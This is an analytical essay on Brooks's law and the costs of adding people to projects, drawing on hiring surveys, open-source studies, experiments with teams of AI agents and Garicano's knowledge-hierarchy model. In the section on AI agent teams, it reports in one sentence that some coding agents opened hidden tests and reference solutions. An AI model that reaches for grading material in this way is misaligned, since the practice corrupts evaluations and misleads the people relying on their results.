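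Gren (2019), in *A fourth explanation to Brooks' Law*, adds a psychological explanation for Brooks's law. In Susan Wheelan's model of group development, a new group first depends on its leader, then argues about roles and goals, then settles into a structure, and finally works at full speed. Gren argues that a newcomer pushes the group back to an earlier stage. This is plausible when the newcomer is a stranger to everyone, but Gren didn't test it on software teams. The argument also assumes that groups develop in a fixed sequence of stages, an idea that did badly when researchers tested it on firms.

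### Links between people

Brooks measured communication by counting pairs. Each of n people can talk to n − 1 others, which makes n(n − 1), but this counts every pair twice, once from each side. The number of links is therefore

n(n − 1)/2

Two people have one communication link, three have three, four have six, and 50 have 1,225. Brooks applied this count only to work in which each part depends on every other part.

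To turn links into lost output, suppose that each colleague takes up a share c of a person's working time. Everyone then has 1 − c(n − 1) left for their own work. In units of what one person could produce alone, the group's output is

n(1 − c(n − 1))

The hypothetical research group in the first section is the case where c is 0.01. Multiplied out, the formula is n + cn − cn². Its slope is 1 + c − 2cn, which reaches zero at

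n = (1 + c)/(2c)

If c is 0.02, each person spends 48 minutes of a 40-hour week communicating with each colleague, and output peaks at about 25 people. If c is 0.05, or two hours per colleague, output peaks at about 10 people. The group of 25 produces only as much as 13 people working alone.

Organizations usually avoid this by splitting into teams, so that c applies only within each team. The table shows what happens to 50 people when c is 0.02 and each team also spends some of one person's time keeping up with each of the other teams.

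| How the 50 people work | Output if each other team takes 10% of one person's time | Output if each other team takes 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One group of 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 teams of 25 | 25.8 | 25 |
| 5 teams of 10 | 39 | 31 |
| 10 teams of 5 | 37 | 1 |

Without teams, 50 people produce about as much as one person alone. Halving c would raise their output to 25.5, but splitting them into five teams would raise it more. Ten teams produce less than five because there are more links between teams, and much less if the teams depend heavily on each other's work. Splitting therefore raises the size limit but doesn't remove it. With teams of ten, output peaks at about 410 people if each team spends 10 percent of one person's time coordinating with each other team, and at about 90 if it spends half.

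Brooks recommended the "surgical team", an idea he took from the IBM researcher Harlan Mills. One very good programmer, the "surgeon", designs and writes the program, and everyone else helps the surgeon work faster. A deputy discusses the design, and others test the code, build tools, edit the documentation, keep records and handle the administration.

If the nine assistants in a team of ten deal mainly with the surgeon, the team regularly uses 9 links instead of 45. In a project of 200 people, the 20 surgeons have 190 links among themselves, compared with 19,900 among the whole staff. But most communication within a team now goes through the surgeon, whose time limits the size of the team much as a manager's time limits the span of control.

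### How much time a late project has left

Communication links explain why a group can be too large, but not why late projects in particular should avoid hiring. The effort spent training newcomers explains that better. The Shape of Code's *How to avoid being a victim of Brooks' law* (2014) treats training as an investment of effort that the newcomer's later work has to make up for.

In a simple version, a newcomer produces nothing for L months and takes up a share t of one incumbent's time. After that, the newcomer adds m to the project's monthly output. Because of the extra links, m is less than one person's full output. The project loses tL during training and recovers it at a rate of m a month, so the newcomer speeds it up only if it has more than

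L(1 + t/m)

months left. If training takes three months and half of an incumbent's time, and m is 1, the project needs more than 4.5 months. If m is 0.5, it needs more than six, and if m is 0.25, more than nine. If m is zero, because the group has reached its size limit or the work can't be divided, the newcomer never makes up the lost time. Brooks's law thus combines a rate limit, which depends on L and t, with a size limit, which depends on m. Later studies of new hires have tried to measure the ramp-up time.

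Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick studied Brooks's law using computer simulations of software projects. In the 1995 edition of his book, Brooks reported their conclusion that adding people to a late project always makes it more expensive but doesn't always make it later. The cost rises even when the newcomers learn the job soon enough to help, because training and communication use up paid time.

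Abdel-Hamid also published two related simulation studies. *The dynamics of software project staffing* (1989) used a model of a real project to test how far a manager could shorten the schedule by adding people. *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation* (1989) found that how quickly people left, joined and settled in could raise a project's cost and duration by as much as 40 to 60 percent.

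These results depend on the costs assumed in the models. Gren looked for scientific articles that investigated Brooks's law in detail and found only one, though the search evidently missed Abdel-Hamid's work. The article Gren found also used a simulation, and it concluded that extra people can rescue a project if they join early enough.

The software consultant Steve McConnell thought that most late projects have much more time left than their managers believe. In *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, McConnell (1999) cites a report that the average business software project overran its original schedule by 120 percent. In a case he considers typical, the manager of a late 12-month project adds two people in month 11 and promises to finish in month 14. The project finishes in month 16, and the developers blame the manager for breaking Brooks's law. But the new date was a guess, and without the extra people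 the project might have finished in month 15 or month 20.

McConnell also thought that Brooks had exaggerated the time needed for training. In Brooks's example, three people work for two months, and then two more join and need a month's training each. McConnell found it absurd that anyone would need a month to learn what three people had done in two months.

Even a month of training does not necessarily make the project later. Suppose nine person-months of work remain, which would take the original three people three months. If one of them spends the first month teaching both newcomers, the other two complete two person-months of work. All five then finish the remaining seven in 1.4 months, for a total of 2.4 months. The project would finish later only if dividing up the work again and testing the result added more than three person-months.

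McConnell is right that the usual anecdotes lack a comparison, but his own advice to "go ahead and add staff" lacks one too, and he gave no data on how much effort training takes. He accepted that every project eventually reaches a point where adding people does harm, and thought that managers who track progress well can tell when they are near it. The choice of person also matters, because L and t are both small for someone who already knows the code and the team. Gren quotes the writer Scott Berkun, who would consider adding a programmer late if that person knew the code and was friends with half the team.

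The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer regards Brooks's law as little more than a description of bad management. In *A theorem of software engineering*, he prefers a result from cost-estimation research by Barry Boehm and McConnell. Each project has a nominal schedule, the best one that a careful estimate produces, and a manager can shorten it by at most about 25 percent by spending more on people. A project that needs three developers for a year could therefore finish in nine months with a larger team, but 36 developers could not finish it in one month.

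Meyer calls this a theorem, but it is a pattern across several empirical studies and cost models, which differ on how much each month saved costs. It mainly concerns how many people a project should plan to use, while Brooks was writing about people who join after a project has fallen behind. Both could be right. If some of the work can't be divided, one would expect a limit on how far money can shorten a schedule.

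### Open-source projects

Open-source software seems to offer data that could settle the argument, because projects publish every commit (a saved set of changes to the code) with its author and date. In 2014, Didier Sornette's group at ETH Zurich analyzed 164 projects, counting the commits and active developers in each five-day period. Maillart and Sornette (2019), in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, report that output rose on average with the number of active developers to the power of 4/3. Output therefore grew superlinearly, or faster than the number of developers, rising to about 2.5 times its previous level when that number doubled. The exponent was smaller in larger groups, and around 1 or less above 30 to 50 active developers.

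The group proposed two explanations. One person's commit might prompt others to contribute, or a few people might be extraordinarily productive, in which case a larger group is more likely to include one of them. If the second explanation is right, adding an ordinary programmer wouldn't make anyone else more productive.

In 2016, Ingo Scholtes and colleagues, also at ETH Zurich, found the opposite in 58 large projects with more than 30,000 developers. They counted everyone who had contributed in the past 295 days as a member of the team. When a team doubled in size, commits per active developer fell by about 15 percent and commits per team member by about 40 percent. Even with the larger drop, total output rose by about 19 percent, so the result doesn't show that these teams had reached their size limit.

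The way a team is defined can produce results like these on its own. Suppose ten regular developers make ten commits a week each. Over the next 42 weeks (roughly 295 days), they keep up that pace while 84 visitors commit one small correction each, or two a week. By Scholtes's definition, the team has grown from 10 to 94 and output per member has fallen from 10 commits a week to 1.1. Counting only people who were active in a given week gives 12 people with an average of 8.5 commits each.

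Short periods can mislead in the other direction. If five developers make two commits each in a quiet week and ten make four each in the week before a release, the number of active people doubles while output quadruples. The project looks strongly superlinear, although nobody has joined the team and the release caused both increases.

How output is measured also matters. Scholtes's group counted the characters people changed, while Sornette's group counted the files changed in each commit. When someone uploads a large body of existing code, the character count can jump enormously while the file count rises much less.

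In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) built a more careful sample. They started with 125 million repositories on the hosting site GitHub and removed copies, abandoned projects and anything that wasn't collaborative software. Nearly 60 percent of the remaining projects had only two to four developers, so they would have learned little about large teams from a random sample. Instead, they sampled from ten size bands, which gave them 201 projects.

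Gote and colleagues found that developers in larger teams were clearly less productive, and attributed this to changes in how people worked together. Scholtes was one of the researchers, so the study does not independently confirm the 2016 result. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) reports that teams of fewer than 20 showed slight economies of scale, and that productivity was lower where people more often had to edit code others had written.

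Gut and Goldman also describe a study of projects with fewer than 20 contributors, in which output grew faster than team size, though less so above ten people. Teams did better when a few people did most of the work and the rest contributed occasionally, an arrangement that resembles Brooks's surgical team.

Gut and Goldman applied each group's method to the other's projects to test whether the groups disagreed because they had studied different projects, as both had suggested. They found a bias in each method. Sornette's group had left out periods in which the link between active developers and output was not statistically significant, which removed many flat relationships. Scholtes's group had included each project's first days, when founders often upload code they wrote earlier, which makes small teams look far more productive than they are. The last column below shows the results without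 the significance filter in Sornette's method and without the first 330 days in Scholtes's.

| Method | Projects | Superlinear with the original method | Superlinear after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sornette's | Sornette's | 147 of 148 | 134 of 148 |
| Sornette's | Scholtes's | 55 of 58 | 42 of 58 |
| Scholtes's | Sornette's | 29 of 159 | 65 of 150 |
| Scholtes's | Scholtes's | 0 of 58 | 11 of 57 |

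The choice of projects explains little of the disagreement, since most projects look superlinear with one method and not with the other. The corrections explain more, but across both sets of projects, 85 percent are still superlinear by Sornette's corrected method and only 37 percent by Scholtes's. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from who counts as a team member and over what period, which Gut and Goldman did not vary.

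The software used to extract the data can also affect a study's conclusions. Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!...I did it again*, repeated three repository studies with four extraction tools. The main conclusions of two studies stayed the same with every tool, but the third study's conclusion changed.

None of this research tests Brooks's law. Most volunteers have no deadline, and they decide when to join, probably choosing projects that are already going well. The studies also measure changes to code, while the law is about when a project finishes. A test would compare late projects that received extra staff with similar ones that did not, and record when each finished.

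### Teams of AI agents

Controlled comparisons are much easier with AI agents, language models that can take actions such as editing files and running programs. Researchers can give the same task to two agents, then four, then eight.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured the performance of 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinating agent did 80.8 percent better than a single agent. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, teams whose agents worked independently did 70.0 percent worse than a single agent. Averaged over all tasks and structures, teams did almost the same as single agents.

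The results fit Brooks's point about tasks that can't be divided. In financial analysis, one agent could read company filings while another read the news. In Minecraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object in three steps. A team had one agent look up the recipe and another check the inventory. The inventory check was unnecessary, and the agents then had to exchange messages about both.

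Teams needed between 58 and 515 percent more turns (rounds of reasoning and response) than a single agent, depending on their structure. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to these measurements in which turns grow in proportion to (n + 0.5)^1.724, where n is the number of agents. They concluded that with more than three or four agents, each agent has too little computing budget left to reason well. But the formula is based on only a handful of averages, and in their test of larger teams, one language model did best with seven agents.

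The experiment also differs from hiring because each team of agents had to share the computing budget of a single agent, whereas another programmer adds 40 hours of work a week. Dividing the same effort among more agents is a harsher test than adding effort. The language models were also from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones are now available.

In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) counted the messages that coding agents sent each other. In one task, they divided a short program's specification among the agents, which had to reassemble the specification. The averages below come from ten runs at each team size.

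| Agents | Possible pairs | Messages per run | Messages per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 6 | 28.5 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 28 | 71.3 | 2.5 |

Going from two agents to eight increased the number of pairs 28-fold but the number of messages only about 12-fold. Much of the increase in messages came from pairs making contact for the first time, usually early in the run. In one batch of runs, 90 percent of the pairs that ever communicated had done so within the first fifth of the messaging period, although in another batch the eight-agent teams took three-fifths of the period to reach that share. These early first contacts are closer to an adjustment cost than to the permanent cost c in the model above.

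The specification had only four parts, so four agents in a team of eight had no part of their own. Across the eight-agent runs of this task, the agents without a part sent 62 percent of the messages, because they had to ask the others for everything.

On a longer, 16-step task, teams of four, eight and 16 agents sent an average of 21.4, 47.0 and 46.8 messages respectively. Destefanis and Aste conclude that growth stops increasing the number of messages sent in the largest teams, which switched from messages between pairs to broadcasts. But a broadcast in a team of 16 has 15 recipients. If every agent reads every broadcast, the number of messages received rises from about 120 with eight agents to about 520 with 16.

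More messages did not always solve the problem. When Destefanis and Aste split an eight-step calculation among two or four agents, nine runs out of ten succeeded. With eight agents, all ten runs failed because the agents disagreed over whether to round the figures at one agent's step or at the next, even though they had discussed rounding in every run. The success rates may be unreliable, because agents in the main experiments could open the hidden tests and the reference solutions, and some did.

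When eight agents had to reassemble a specification, requiring them to coordinate through shared files reduced the text they generated by about 42 percent. The same rule increased the text by about 10 percent on a task where each agent's work fed into the next and the agents were already passing work through files.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, measured teams of one to 32 agents on eight web-development tasks. Text processed per agent was lowest at around eight agents, which they call the optimal population. But the total kept rising as they added agents, and an agent may process less text because it has less to do, so this result doesn't mean that eight is the best team size.

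They also built a version of Brooks's surgical team. On five tasks, it completed 85.7 percent of the required functions and took about a third longer than the coding tool Claude Code, which completed 82.0 percent. The comparison is a weak test of Brooks's idea, because the central agent divided up the work and combined the results, more like a manager than Brooks's surgeon, who writes the program.

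Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, asks what agents do to coordination among the people who direct them. The answer comes from a model, and Liang did not fit it to any data. In slightly different notation, the time that n people need to finish a task is

hE/n + (β + γτ)n

where E is the size of the task and h is the human effort per unit of it. The ordinary cost of coordinating with each additional person is β. Agents multiply each person's output by τ, and γ is the cost of fitting that extra output together with everyone else's. The time is shortest when

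n = √(hE/(β + γτ))

With Liang's assumed values, the best team size is 100 people without AI and 18 with agents that multiply output by ten. Liang calls this the "AI-era Brooks's Law" and argues that agents make large teams less efficient because everyone produces more for the others to integrate.

Most of the drop occurs because Liang also assumes that agents reduce the human effort per unit of work to a tenth. This alone lowers the best team size from 100 to about 32. The extra integration work accounts only for the fall from 32 to 18. If the organization used its agents to take on a task ten times as large, the best team size would rise to about 58. If agents did most of the integration themselves, γ could be close to zero, and they would add very little to the coordination work among people.

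## What new hires cost the people who train them

Penrose and Brooks both assumed that newcomers use up the time of people who already know the work, but neither measured how much. Later researchers have tried to, mostly by surveying employers or by tracking a team's output as people join and leave.

### A ramp-up curve

Suppose a newcomer's output rises steadily from zero to the normal level for the job over nine months, and a colleague spends a fifth of their time helping for the first six. After t months, up to the ninth, the newcomer has produced t²/18 months' worth of normal output. The colleague has given up 0.2t months of work by then, a total that stops rising at 1.2 after month six.

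These are equal at 3.6 months, so it takes the newcomer until the fourth month to make up for the colleague's time. Before then, the team is behind by at most about a fifth of a month's work. If the colleague normally produces twice as much as an ordinary employee, it takes until the seventh month.

This leaves out recruitment and pay. The last column below includes them, assuming that finding the newcomer took one month of staff time and that the newcomer's monthly pay equals the value of 0.7 months of normal output.

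| Months since start | Newcomer's output | Colleague's lost time | Balance | Balance after recruitment and pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | −4.4 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 3.3 | −4.0 |
| 12 | 7.5 | 1.2 | 6.3 | −3.1 |
| 18 | 13.5 | 1.2 | 12.3 | −1.3 |
| 24 | 19.5 | 1.2 | 18.3 | 0.5 |

When everything is counted, the hire breaks even in month 23. A newcomer who leaves after a year has made up for the colleague's time six times over but still leaves the employer with a net loss of 3.1 months of output. If an identical replacement starts the next day and stays, the break-even point moves to month 45.

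The colleague's 1.2 months are a tenth of a working year. In the growth-rate model for Penrose's theory, a group that spends 80 percent of its time on current work could triple in size in a year at that rate. Few organizations could do that comfortably, so either training takes much more time or newcomers burden the group in other ways.

### What employers report

Surveys of employers suggest that the colleague's time in the example is about right. *Hiring costs and labor market tightness* (Muehlemann and Strupler Leiser, 2018) reports that hiring a skilled worker in Switzerland costs about 16 weeks of wages. Searching accounts for 21 percent of this, and informal instruction by colleagues accounts for 26 percent, or about four weeks. The remaining 53 percent, about eight and a half weeks, is formal training and the newcomer's low output at first. Even if all of that were lost output, a newcomer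 who started at zero and improved steadily would reach full output in about four months, so the nine months in the example would be slow for a typical skilled job in Switzerland.

Each hire also seems to cost more when a firm hires faster, as a rate limit requires. In *The costs of hiring skilled workers*, Blatter, Muehlemann and Schenker (2012) found that Swiss firms spent an average of 10 to 17 weeks of wages per hire, depending on the firm's size, but that an additional hire could cost as much as 24 weeks of wages. Costs also rose with the number of hires relative to the skilled workforce, so the increase wasn't only because large firms hire more people. The study found no sign of a fixed cost, which counts against the idea that firms save effort by hiring in batches.

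Total hiring costs rise less steeply than the usual squared formula implies. Muehlemann's *The Structure of Hiring Costs in Germany* finds that hiring 1 percent more people raises these costs by 1.3 percent. At that rate, doubling the number of hires multiplies the cost by about 2.5, rather than by four as in the squared formula. For the research group in the first section, spreading 20 hires over four years would save about a third of the hiring cost, not the three-quarters implied by the squared formula.

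The time it takes to train a new hire also depends on how many other employers are hiring. *Beggars cannot be choosers* (Linckh, Muehlemann and Pfeifer, 2024) found that German firms responded to a tighter labor market by accepting weaker candidates and training them more. It found no sign that they raised starting pay. When the market was one standard deviation tighter, newcomers took 10 percent longer to adapt and needed 12 percent more hours of informal training. If every organization in a small field tries to grow at once, each newcomer will probably take up more of the existing staff's time.

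These surveys rely on employers' estimates, which are probably least accurate for colleagues' time. Kuhn and Yu (2019), in *How Costly is Turnover?*, avoided the problem by using daily sales at 118 menswear stores run by one Chinese company. Each store had a team of two to seven people. One resignation cost the company about 63 days of a worker's wages, even though the job was fairly routine. Integrating the replacement accounted for about a quarter of the lost output. Nearly two-thirds came before the worker left, which Kuhn and Yu attribute partly to colleagues spending time on recruitment and partly to lower morale.

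### How long people keep learning

Nine months is a reasonable guess for how long software developers take to become fully trained. In *Developer Fluency* (2010), Minghui Zhou and Audris Mockus measured how many tasks developers completed each month as they gained experience on a project. The number leveled off within a few months in three small and medium projects and within a year in a large one. After adjusting for task difficulty, though, they found that productivity kept rising for all three years they measured, so a developer who looks fully trained after nine months may still be taking the easier tasks.

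Nurses also keep improving for years. Bartel, Beaulieu and colleagues (2014), in *Human Capital and Productivity in a Team Environment*, studied 907,993 patients in 151 nursing units at American veterans' hospitals. They compared each patient's length of stay with the length predicted from the diagnosis and other characteristics, then compared months within the same unit and year. Stays were about 1.3 percent shorter when the registered nurses averaged one more year of experience on the unit. Experience elsewhere in the same hospital made no clear difference, and neither did extra hours from temporary agency nurses. This is good evidence for Penrose's view that much of what experienced people know is useful only where they learned it.

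Changes in staff also lengthened patients' stays, beyond their effect on average experience. Stays were about 0.8 percent longer, or about an hour for a five-day stay, in months when a unit hired a nurse without losing an experienced one. The increase was about the same when a unit lost an experienced nurse without hiring. Bartel and colleagues found no significant effect in the following month.

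Their estimates also suggest roughly how much a new nurse adds at first. A typical unit had 16 patients and, judging by its shifts, about 12 registered nurses. The extra hours from one more full-time nurse would shorten stays by about 1.2 percent. The disruption would offset 0.8 points of that, and the drop in average experience would offset another 0.5 if the other nurses averaged five years on the unit. So the new nurse would add roughly nothing in the first month, as in the ramp-up curve, but the unit would be better off from the second month.

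Employers seem to find experienced people hard to replace. In *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024) studied what happened at German firms after 34,000 workers died unexpectedly. On average, the remaining workers' wages rose and they became more likely to stay. The wage gains went mostly to people in the same occupation as the worker who died. If firms could easily hire an equally good outsider, they would have no reason to pay the remaining workers more. Jäger and colleagues conclude that replacing incumbents is very costly, but that cost includes finding a replacement as well as training them.

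### Team familiarity

When its members change, a team loses, among other things, their experience of working with each other. *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance* (Huckman, Staats and Upton, 2009) examines this at Wipro, an Indian software company. It measures familiarity by the average number of times each pair on a team had worked together before. More familiar teams performed better, as did teams whose members had spent more years in the same role, but years at the company had no consistent effect.

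Huckman and Staats (2013), in *The Hidden Benefits of Keeping Teams Intact*, studied 1,004 projects with 11,376 employees. A 50 percent increase in team familiarity was associated with 19 percent fewer defects and 30 percent smaller deviations from budget. The causal effect is probably somewhat smaller, since managers may keep a team together because it works well.

Familiarity, measured as the average number of times each pair in a team has worked together, falls quickly when strangers join. If each pair in a team of five has worked together four times, adding one stranger reduces the average from 4 to 2.7, because five of the 15 pairs are now new. Replacing one of the five reduces it to 2.4, and doubling the team to ten by adding five strangers reduces it to 0.9. A colleague can give each newcomer the same amount of training in every case, but in the team of ten, most pairs have never worked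 together and don't know how each other works.

Huckman and Staats also cite evidence from aviation. In a NASA study, tired flight crews who knew each other made about half as many errors as rested crews of strangers. They also cite research finding that 73 percent of commercial aviation incidents happen on a crew's first day together, but that figure means little unless we know what share of all flights have such a crew.

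Most of this evidence comes from fairly routine work. Huckman and Staats say that familiarity may matter less in creative work, where new people bring new ideas, and that people who work together for too long may go stale. So a research group might lose less than a software team when a stranger joins, though nobody seems to have measured this.

### Engineers who sit near their colleagues

*Unpacking Team Familiarity*, a study of software projects at a large Indian company, found that teams benefited much more from having worked together in the same place than at a distance. The best evidence of why this might be, and of who is worse off as a result, comes from *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023, revised 2026), a study of software engineers at a large American online retailer.

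The engineers were 29 years old on average and had been at the company for an average of 1.4 years. Before their code could go live, colleagues had to review it and write comments. Some teams sat together in one building, while others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart, often because there was no free desk near the team when someone joined. When the offices closed in 2020, everyone worked remotely, so no team sat together any more. If sitting together increases feedback, the teams that had shared a building should have lost more feedback than the split teams.

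While the offices were open, engineers whose teams sat together received 23.9 percent more comments on each program (a single set of changes to the code) than engineers on split teams. After the offices closed, the gap shrank to about 7 percent. Emanuel and colleagues estimate that sitting together increased comments by 18.3 percent, or about one and a half per program. Only comments from teammates changed. If the teams that sat together had been working on harder code before the closure, comments from other reviewers should have changed too.

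New and young engineers gained the most, while those who were neither new nor young had no detectable gain. Engineers seem to have learned something lasting from the feedback. During the closure, when everyone received similar amounts of feedback, engineers who had previously sat with their teams were 3.1 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug.

This reduced senior engineers' output. While the offices were open, those who sat with their teams wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month for the company's main body of code than those on split teams, and the gap disappeared when the offices closed. Comparing that loss with the average engineer's output of about two such programs a month would exaggerate it, because engineers also worked on other code. Later data cover all their code. After the company began asking staff to come in three days a week, engineers on teams based in one place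 wrote 0.91 fewer programs a month, a drop of 11.7 percent, mainly among experienced engineers.

The later figure is less reliable. On a typical day, engineers on those teams sat near 27 percent of their teammates, compared with 13 percent for the others, a small difference to cause such a large loss. The result was also barely statistically significant.

Mentoring better explains why senior engineers wrote less when sitting with their teams than office distractions do. Distractions should also have affected junior engineers, but they wrote as many programs when sitting with their teams as when apart. However, the study measured comments and programs, not hours spent teaching. One senior engineer at the company called the findings "a punch in the gut" because she had felt more productive at home but worried that she was mentoring less.

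A new hire can reduce the training that others get. Most teams met by video if any member sat elsewhere, so one newcomer without a nearby desk could move all of a team's meetings online. When this happened, the original teammates exchanged about 1.7 fewer comments per program, even though they still sat together. Only 16 teams gained such a newcomer and the estimate is imprecise, but adding a newcomer who sat with the team had no such effect.

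The company didn't keep all the benefits of the training either. During the closure, 1.2 percent of engineers from teams that had sat together left for better jobs each month, compared with 0.9 percent of those from split teams. By the end, almost a quarter of the first group and a sixth of the second had done so. In the ramp-up example, an early departure delayed the break-even date by almost two years, and these results suggest that better training can make such departures more likely.

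### AI assistance for newcomers

An AI assistant could help newcomers become productive sooner and answer some of the questions they now ask senior colleagues. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company gradually introduced a tool that suggested replies. With the tool, agents resolved 15 percent more issues an hour on average, and new and less skilled agents gained the most. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it.

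Customer support is well suited to a tool that learns from good agents' past solutions, because many customers have the same problems. A newcomer to a research project often needs to know which question is worth asking, and past answers help less with that.

Newcomers can also produce more without learning more. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a software library they had never used. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant. That half finished only slightly faster, a difference that could have been chance, and averaged 50 percent on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others. Those who asked the assistant for explanations tended to learn more than those who had it write the code.

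The experiment involved one short session and an assistant that newer models have since surpassed, so it can't show how well someone would do the job after nine months. The support agents, by contrast, had months to learn. An assistant that raises a newcomer's output brings the break-even date forward, but if the newcomer learns less, the organization may later have fewer people who can check difficult work and train the next recruits.

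### A research nonprofit's experience

The most detailed account for open-ended research is a first-hand one from GiveWell, a charity evaluator. *We can’t (simply) buy capacity*, its blog post from around 2013, explains why it was short of staff even though it had enough money to hire more people. According to the post, growth "often lowers rather than raises capacity in the short term".

Besides training new analysts, GiveWell's senior staff had to check enough of each analyst's research to know how good it was before GiveWell could rely on it. Résumés and interviews of an hour or two predicted performance very poorly, and some people who looked outstanding on paper were a bad fit. GiveWell therefore preferred to start people on a trial basis, much as AI safety organizations later used short fellowships. Some hires and trials took up more staff time than they saved.

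GiveWell also struggled to find work for newcomers. A good first assignment had to be useful, easy to evaluate and doable without much experience, and GiveWell's work changed so quickly that such assignments were rare. Senior staff usually had to do a new kind of research themselves, sometimes after several false starts, before they understood it well enough to hand over. Bookkeeping and simple web development were much easier to delegate, because GiveWell knew what good work looked like and could judge candidates by their experience.

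This helps explain why an organization may be unable to triple in a year even if each recruit needs little instruction. The surveys measure the hours colleagues spend instructing a newcomer, but in work like GiveWell's, senior people also have to choose the candidate, define the task and judge the result. Only a few people can do this, and they are usually those whose own work is hardest to replace. The organization can grow faster once a recruit is good enough to take over some of the hiring and training, an ability GiveWell called "capacity for capacity building".

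GiveWell gave no figures for the staff time involved, partly because it couldn't discuss individual employees. Still, its account is more believable because telling donors that money isn't the main obstacle works against its own fundraising. GiveWell did say money was necessary, but it considered predictable income over several years more important than cash in hand, since it could take 6 to 12 months or more from the start of a search to a new hire's first day. Adding that delay to the ramp-up example puts the break-even date about two and a third to nearly three years after the search begins.

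## Knowledge hierarchies: experts who handle the exceptions, 2000 onward

Even people trained years ago bring some problems to a more expert colleague, so part of the demand on experts never ends. Since 2000, economists have built a theory of organizations around this demand. It treats managers mainly as people who can solve problems their staff can't, and it predicts how many people each manager can help.

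The theory grew out of an older one about managerial talent. Lucas (1978), in *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms*, assumed that people differ in this talent and asked who would become a manager and how many workers each manager would have. A manager's talent makes all their workers more productive, but each extra worker adds less output because the same talent is spread over more people.

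A simple formula with this property sets a firm's output equal to x√n, where x is the manager's talent and n is the number of workers. If x is 20 and each worker is paid 1 unit of output, the manager earns the most with 100 workers, who produce 200 units, for a profit of 100. A manager with twice the talent would have 400 workers and a profit of 400. Garicano adds in an online summary that under Lucas's theory, growth rates are unrelated to firm size only if output is proportional to a power of n, as it is here.

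In Lucas's model, a manager's talent therefore limits the size of the firm. But Lucas did not specify what a talented manager does for the workers.

### Garicano's model

In a model the economist Luis Garicano proposed in 2000, a worker meets a stream of problems, some common and some rare, and produces nothing until somebody solves them. Anyone can learn to solve any kind of problem, but learning takes the same effort whether the problem comes up every day or once a year.

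Teaching everybody everything would therefore be wasteful. Workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the exceptions to an expert who has learned to solve them. *Knowledge-Based Hierarchies*, a survey of the theory by Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), describes this arrangement with the economist Harold Demsetz's phrase "direction substitutes for education".

Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, give a simplified version with one level of experts. F is the share of problems that a worker solves alone, so the worker asks about the remaining 1 − F. A worker who asked about everything would take up a share h of one expert's time. The actual share is h(1 − F), and the number of workers one expert can serve is

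s = 1/(h(1 − F))

If h is 0.2 and workers solve 80 percent of their problems, each worker takes up 4 percent of the expert's time, and the span is 25. If they solve only 30 percent, each takes up 14 percent, and the span is about 7.

These experts spend all their time answering questions. A manager with only 12 hours of a 40-hour week for supervision could serve seven of the first group or two of the second.

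The formula limits the size of the team under one expert, but it also implies a limit on how fast the team can grow if F rises with experience. Suppose F is 30 percent for newcomers and reaches 80 percent after a year. An expert with 20 trained workers has 20 percent of the week left, and a newcomer needs 14 percent, so the team can add one. A year later it can add one more. Once there are 22 trained workers, the expert has only 12 percent of the week left, which is too little for another newcomer. The team then stops growing three short of its size limit, unless the expert gives someone less help than they need for a year.

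A larger organization can have several levels of experts. If 100 workers pass up 20 percent of their problems and h is 0.2, the organization needs four full-time experts, each of whom would have to know how to solve every problem. The four could instead learn to solve only the moderately rare problems and pass the hardest 5 percent of the total to a fifth expert. The organization then pays for one more expert, but only one person has to know how to solve the rarest problems.

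Garicano's model puts no limit on the size of the whole organization. An organization with 200 workers needs twice as many experts as one with 100, and output per person stays the same. Williamson reached the opposite conclusion because he assumed that each extra layer distorts the top manager's intentions. In Garicano's model, everyone wants the problem solved, and the only drawback of asking for help is the time it takes.

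### Cheaper questions and cheaper learning

A firm also has to decide how much its workers should learn. They should keep learning to solve new kinds of problems until learning the next kind would cost more than the experts' time it would save.

Suppose a job involves ten kinds of problem, which make up 40, 20, 12, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 1 and 1 percent of the problems that come up. Learning to solve one kind costs 3 percent of a worker's yearly output, and an expert costs as much as two workers produce. If h is 0.2, asking an expert about the fourth kind would use time worth 3.2 percent of a worker's output, so workers learn to solve it themselves. Asking about the fifth kind would use time worth only 2.4 percent, so they ask. Workers therefore learn four kinds and solve 80 percent of their problems without help.

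The table shows how the best choice changes when questions take less of an expert's time, or when learning gets cheaper.

| Change | h | Cost of learning one kind | Solved by workers alone | Span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 3% | 80% | 25 |
| Questions take a quarter less time | 0.15 | 3% | 72% | 24 |
| Questions take half the time | 0.1 | 3% | 60% | 25 |
| Questions take a quarter of the time | 0.05 | 3% | 40% | 33 |
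| Learning costs half as much | 0.2 | 1.5% | 95% | 100 |

Easier communication makes workers less knowledgeable, because asking for help becomes more worthwhile than learning. Bloom and colleagues compare these workers to ambassadors, who once decided on war and peace because they couldn't ask anyone at home, but now take instructions. Easier access to knowledge makes workers more knowledgeable, as with the authors' example of nurses who can now diagnose many complaints that used to need a doctor.

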